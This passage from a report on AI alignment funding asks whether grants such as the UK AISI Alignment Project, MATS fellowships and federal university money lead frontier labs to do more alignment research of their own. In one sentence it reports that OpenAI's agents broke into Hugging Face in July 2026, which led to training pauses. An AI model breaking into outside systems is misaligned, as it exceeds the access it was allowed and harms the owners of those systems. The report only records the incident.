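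Rapid growth could also lower the quality of the research. In Popp's energy data, even doubling a country's budget did not reduce the number of extra papers per dollar. But in three of the four technologies, a 10% increase in the number of papers was associated with 1.7% to 1.9% fewer citations per paper, perhaps because funders had moved on to weaker projects. Coefficient's commitments are on track to almost triple in a year, a much larger change, but it expects to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets.

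## What does AI's own record show?

No published study appears to estimate how outside alignment funding affects what frontier labs spend on alignment. The indirect evidence is a few cases in which labs gave money to an outside fund, hired people from a training programme, or changed their safety work for other reasons. These cases are fairly good evidence that labs will contribute to a fund somebody else runs, weak evidence that training programmes supply labs with alignment researchers, and almost no evidence that grants have led a lab to do more alignment research of its own.

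### A fund that labs help to pay for

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, launched its pooled fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. The fund started with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Its first backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Schmidt Sciences and public bodies in Britain and Canada. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the total at over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

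This looks like public money drawing in private money, and the gift probably did increase outside research. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 teams applied, and that AISI asked 101 for full proposals and funded 60. The average grant was therefore about £450,000, so OpenAI's money could pay for about 12 projects. OpenAI says its gift had no influence on selection and allowed the fund to support more projects that reviewers had already vetted.

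It is harder to tell whether OpenAI spent more on alignment overall. OpenAI says the gift complements its internal alignment work, but does not say whether the money came on top of its internal budget. Even if it did, the gift alone would not count as crowding in, because it pays for other people's research. To count, OpenAI would also have to do more research itself, for example by assigning staff to follow up the grantees' results.

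OpenAI might also have given the money to outside researchers anyway. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a fund of more than $10 million that began in October 2023, with support from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. These companies were paying for outside safety research well before the Alignment Project existed. Publicity also seems to have played a part in the new gift, since Britain's deputy prime minister announced it at the end of an international AI summit in India. A company that wanted good news for the summit could have chosen another cause.

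On the other hand, the Alignment Project made it easy to give. AISI had already found the applicants and arranged expert reviews, and OpenAI mentions both as reasons for choosing the fund. A lab without staff to select grants might otherwise have given less or later. OpenAI's $7.5 million was also large compared with the earlier fund, which raised a little over $10 million from all its backers. The Alignment Project therefore probably attracted some money that outside researchers would not otherwise have received, but nobody can say how much.

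The gift is too small to reveal much about OpenAI's own alignment budget. OpenAI's president expected the company to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. At that rate, $7.5 million is about 80 minutes of spending, and OpenAI could have given it without cutting any internal project. But the sum is substantial for outside researchers. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, funded only about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024.

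The other companies' contributions are even harder to assess. Manifund notes that no individual backer's amount has been published, apart from OpenAI's. AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and Transformer reported that Anthropic would also provide computing. Credits may cost a company much less than their face value.

In October 2026, the British government promised £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab and another £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures. OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in model credits to support the work, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. At face value, that is up to £1.21 for each £1 of public money, but the labs' real contribution depends on what the credits cost them to provide. If, for example, £1 of credits costs a lab 25p in computing,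 the offer would cost £50 million, or 30p for each £1 of public money, and less if researchers didn't use all the credits. If chips are so scarce that researchers displace paying customers, the cost would be closer to £200 million. The offer is also for biosecurity, so it shows only that labs are willing to join public programmes.

Whether the Alignment Project leads to more research at the labs will depend on what its grantees produce. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are using the theory of incentives and information to design rules for AI systems. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Labs are unlikely to drop their own projects because of this work, but they may not follow it up.

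A third project seems more likely to get a lab's attention. Two Stanford researchers are studying a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, in the hope of making the results of training more predictable. They will also test whether a related change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. A lab might follow up the project just for the speed, and its research spending would then rise without any increase in alignment research.

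A steady flow of results from the fund would give labs a reason to hire, but they also cannot count on one. UK AISI said in February that applications for a second round would open in the summer of 2026. AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to run other academic grant programmes.

A funder can also pay for something that only labs can do, which makes the labs' response easier to see. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between frontier labs that address security risks before a model is deployed. According to Manifund, Jaan Tallinn, who also backed the 2023 fund, will give at least $5 million, and another $5 million if other funders contribute twice as much. If labs begin such inspections, an evaluator would still have to ask whether public pressure would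 have led to them without the prize.

### Federal grants and company money in universities

The best statistical precedent for this kind of co-funding comes from American universities. *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, 2016) tracks funding for 3,460 science fields, roughly equivalent to departments, at 266 universities from 2010 to 2014. A 1% increase in federal funding was associated with 0.47% more funding from companies, 0.41% more from non-profits and 0.22% more from state and local governments.

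These percentages amount to little money, because the federal government provided 63% of university research funding and companies only 5% to 6%. For the average life science department at a public university, a 1% increase in federal money was about $224,000. That increase was associated with $8,900 more from companies and $12,800 more from non-profits, or about 4 and 6 cents per federal dollar. Lanahan and colleagues cite two earlier studies with much higher figures. One found 62 cents of company money for each dollar of federal basic research funding, and the other found 26 cents of non-federal money for each federal dollar in the life sciences.

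Lanahan and colleagues do not claim that federal money caused the increases. A department that hires a star scientist may attract more money from every source. To account for lasting differences between departments, they looked at changes within each one, and they used earlier funding levels to predict later changes. That second step works only if earlier funding is not otherwise connected to the new company money. The model failed a standard test of this assumption, although they point out that the test is unreliable for models like theirs, which had 61 such predictors.

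The treatment of departments without company money is another weakness. A third of the observations had none, and since zero has no logarithm, the researchers entered it as $1. A department that goes from nothing to $10,000 then has a logarithmic change of

ln(10,000) − ln(1) ≈ 9.2

while one that goes from $1 million to $1.1 million has a change of only about 0.1. The first change counts for almost a hundred times as much as the second, even though the second department gained ten times as much money. The estimates may therefore depend heavily on whether a department has any company money at all.

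For mathematics and computer science, the subjects closest to AI, the study found no effect that held up across its models. But among the departments with the most research funding, a 1% increase in federal money was associated with 1.2% more company money and 1.1% more non-profit money, the largest effects in the study. This group contained only 119 departments, and a 95% confidence interval for the company figure runs from about 0.3% to 2.1%. The way the researchers chose the group may also have inflated the result. A department qualified if its total research spending was in the top quarter for its field in at least one of the five years, and that total included company money. Departments that gained federal and company money together were therefore more likely to qualify.

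If the pattern is real, government alignment grants to leading computer science departments might encourage labs to fund the same departments. The Alignment Project seems to have attracted more than a few cents per dollar, since OpenAI gave 26p for each £1 from all the other backers. But that is an average for the whole fund, whereas Lanahan and colleagues estimated how company money changes when federal money increases. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have given more to a larger fund. Their study also measured what companies gave to universities, so it can't show whether those companies did more research themselves.

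### Where trained researchers go

Training should be a more promising way to increase a lab's own research, because Arora and colleagues found that people trained at universities had the clearest positive effect on companies. MATS, a 12-week research fellowship in AI alignment, governance and security, publishes some information about where its graduates work. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, 446 people had taken part over four years. Fellows receive housing, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, and their mentors come from places including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

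*Apply to MATS 9.0* says that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. It counts more than 200 at a group of employers that includes the three labs, AISI, the think tank RAND and several non-profits. It gives no separate figure for the labs, so we can't tell whether they employ 50 of these people or 150.

Both sources are advertisements for the fellowship, and surveys of former fellows have problems too. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses a survey from the third quarter of 2025 with 123 respondents, roughly a quarter of all fellows up to then. It warns that answering was voluntary and that respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful. It also treats their opinions of how much MATS helped as subjective, because the survey had no comparison group.

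Some graduates work on making models more capable. In an earlier survey, described in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, three people who had completed the full programme before the winter of 2023–24 said they were working on AI capabilities. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, and one of the two also worked on alignment. Three people are too few to estimate a rate, but their cases show that training funded for safety reasons can add to a lab's other research.

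Even when a graduate joins an alignment team, the team may not grow, because the lab might otherwise have hired someone else. In a hypothetical example, 100 people complete a fellowship and 25 of them take alignment jobs at labs. If 15 of them would have found such jobs anyway, 10 got theirs because of the fellowship. If the labs would have filled 7 of those 10 positions with other people, their alignment teams are only 3 people larger.

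Whether the fellowship increases the amount of alignment research a lab pays for depends on what limits the lab's hiring. A lab with money for ten alignment researchers and dozens of good applicants will hire ten with or without the fellowship. If it can find only seven people it wants, three more graduates could fill the empty positions. The fellowship can still be useful in the first case, since the lab may hire better people and the applicants it turns down may join a non-profit.

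What the fellowship provides also matters. New research skills increase the number of people who can do the work, but a respected name on a CV or an introduction to somebody at a lab may only change which applicant gets the job. Labs' own staff serve as mentors, which makes introductions likely. The labs are also contributing researchers' time that might otherwise have gone to their own alignment work.

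MATS could learn more by comparing applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, much as Azoulay and colleagues compared research areas near the NIH's funding cut-off. This became easier in summer 2026, when MATS first reviewed applications centrally instead of letting each research stream decide. Following both groups for a few years would show whether the fellowship helped people enter the field. To learn whether it enlarged the labs' teams, evaluators would also need to know how many positions the labs had and how long they stayed empty.

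### Public contracts that came with data

Better causal evidence exists that governments can stimulate AI companies, but through a different kind of support. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), by Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, studies Chinese facial recognition companies that sold software to public security agencies. Some of the contracts gave the companies access to large amounts of surveillance video.

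Beraja and colleagues used each agency's capacity to collect video to estimate how much data its contracts offered. They compared how companies' software output changed after contracts with a lot of data and those with little. Companies with data-rich contracts later developed substantially more commercial software. One reason the researchers give is that a company can use the same data, or an algorithm trained on it, for both government and commercial products.

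Both groups of companies had government contracts, so the comparison mainly isolates the effect of data rather than public money. The companies also received the data directly, and most of their competitors could not get it. An alignment grant instead pays an outside group, which usually publishes its results for every lab to read. The study also measured how much commercial software the companies produced, which can rise without more research spending. The study therefore gives little reason to expect alignment grants to lead labs to spend more on their own research.

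It does suggest that a public body might influence labs by supplying something they can't easily obtain. For example, a government could let labs test their models against cases that experts wrote using confidential knowledge of security threats. A lab would have to spend its own staff time and computing to use them. But surveillance video improved products the companies could sell, whereas test cases might only reveal expensive faults, so labs might be less eager to use them.

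### What else changes labs' safety work

A lab's own decisions can affect its alignment research more than outside funders do. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years. In May 2024, both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had never provided the promised 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

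Outside funding was growing at the time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for instance, gave $33 million in 2023 and $41 million in 2024, according to Manifund. But there is no sign that grants played any part in OpenAI's treatment of the team, or that outside money crowded out the company's alignment research. The public accounts of the dispute concern OpenAI's own priorities.

The pledge also shows why promises are a poor measure of research. It covered 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so its share of the total would have shrunk as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power had tripled, the 20% would have become about 7%.

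Incidents can change a lab's behaviour much faster than grants can. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), reported that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

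OpenAI's research computing costs perhaps $33 billion a year, or almost $1.3 billion every two weeks. If the pause delayed only 1% of that two-week total, it affected about $13 million of computing, more than OpenAI gave to the Alignment Project. But pausing training is not itself alignment research, and OpenAI could have used the chips to study what went wrong, train other models or serve customers.

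Public money also increased after the incidents. In October, the British government announced another £120 million for AISI, more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the announcement came amid growing concern about AI's cyber risks, after security incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic. As with Gleevec, the same news could raise both public and private spending, though here the news was bad. Larger safety budgets at the labs in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence of crowding in.

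An evaluator could partly avoid this problem by comparing research topics instead of yearly totals. The 41 proposals that AISI shortlisted but did not fund could serve as a comparison group for the 60 it funded. The £12 million that arrived in February 2026 makes the comparison more useful, because it paid for about 27 projects at the average grant size, and many of these were probably close to the cut-off. If reviewers scored those projects about the same as the proposals that narrowly missed, and labs later did more research on the funded topics, the grants would be a likely reason.

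The numbers are probably too small for a firm answer, though. Suppose labs followed up 6 of the 60 funded projects and did research similar to 2 of the 41 unfunded ones. The rate would be about twice as high for the funded projects, but chance could easily explain the difference. Some unfunded teams may also have found money elsewhere, which would make the grants look less effective than they were.

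### Measuring the response without patents

Patents are a poor guide to what labs do with alignment research, since labs protect most of their methods by keeping them secret. The table lists some alternatives, including references in system cards, which are reports labs publish about a new model's abilities and risks.

| Measure | What it could reveal | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Number of alignment staff | Whether a lab's own team grows | A lab can rename existing jobs, and a headcount misses research done by AI agents |
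| Computing used for alignment | Whether a lab puts scarce resources into the work | The result depends on how the lab classifies work that makes a model both safer and more capable |
| References to outside work in system cards | Whether a lab uses outside results | Labs may cite partners as a courtesy and adopt other methods without saying so |
| Experiments that test outside results | Whether grants lead to follow-up research | Labs may publish only results that make them look good |
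| Gifts to outside researchers | Whether public funds attract lab money | Credits may cost less than their face value, and none of the money pays for the lab's own research |

For crowding in, the amount of computing a lab gives to alignment research matters more than alignment's share of the lab's research computing. If a lab doubles its research computing while alignment's share falls from 6% to 4%, alignment research gets a third more computing than before. A critic could accurately report the smaller share while the lab accurately reported growth in its alignment work, so computing figures can mislead even when a lab classifies everything correctly.

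Headcounts are becoming less informative as AI does more of the research. In Anthropic's sample week, safety's share of computing was twice as high for research done by AI as for AI research overall. A lab could therefore greatly expand its alignment research without hiring anyone. It could also hire more alignment researchers but give them too little computing to do much, which was Leike's complaint about OpenAI. Counting both staff and computing is therefore more useful than counting either alone.

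Counts of references in system cards need adjusting for how many cards a lab publishes and how long they are. If a lab cites outside groups 10 times in two cards one year and 20 times in five cards the next, the total has doubled but the average per card has fallen from 5 to 4. Many references will also be to groups that tested the model before release, which shows that the lab used outside evaluators but not that it did more research as a result.

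Some of these problems would be smaller if funders asked labs about their plans before announcing a grant. A lab could tell an independent evaluator, in confidence, which alignment projects it intended to start over the next year and how many people and chips each would get. The evaluator could then compare those plans with what the lab did, on subjects with and without grants. A lab might still give misleading answers. For example, it could hide its plans for a subject so that a funder would pay for the work.
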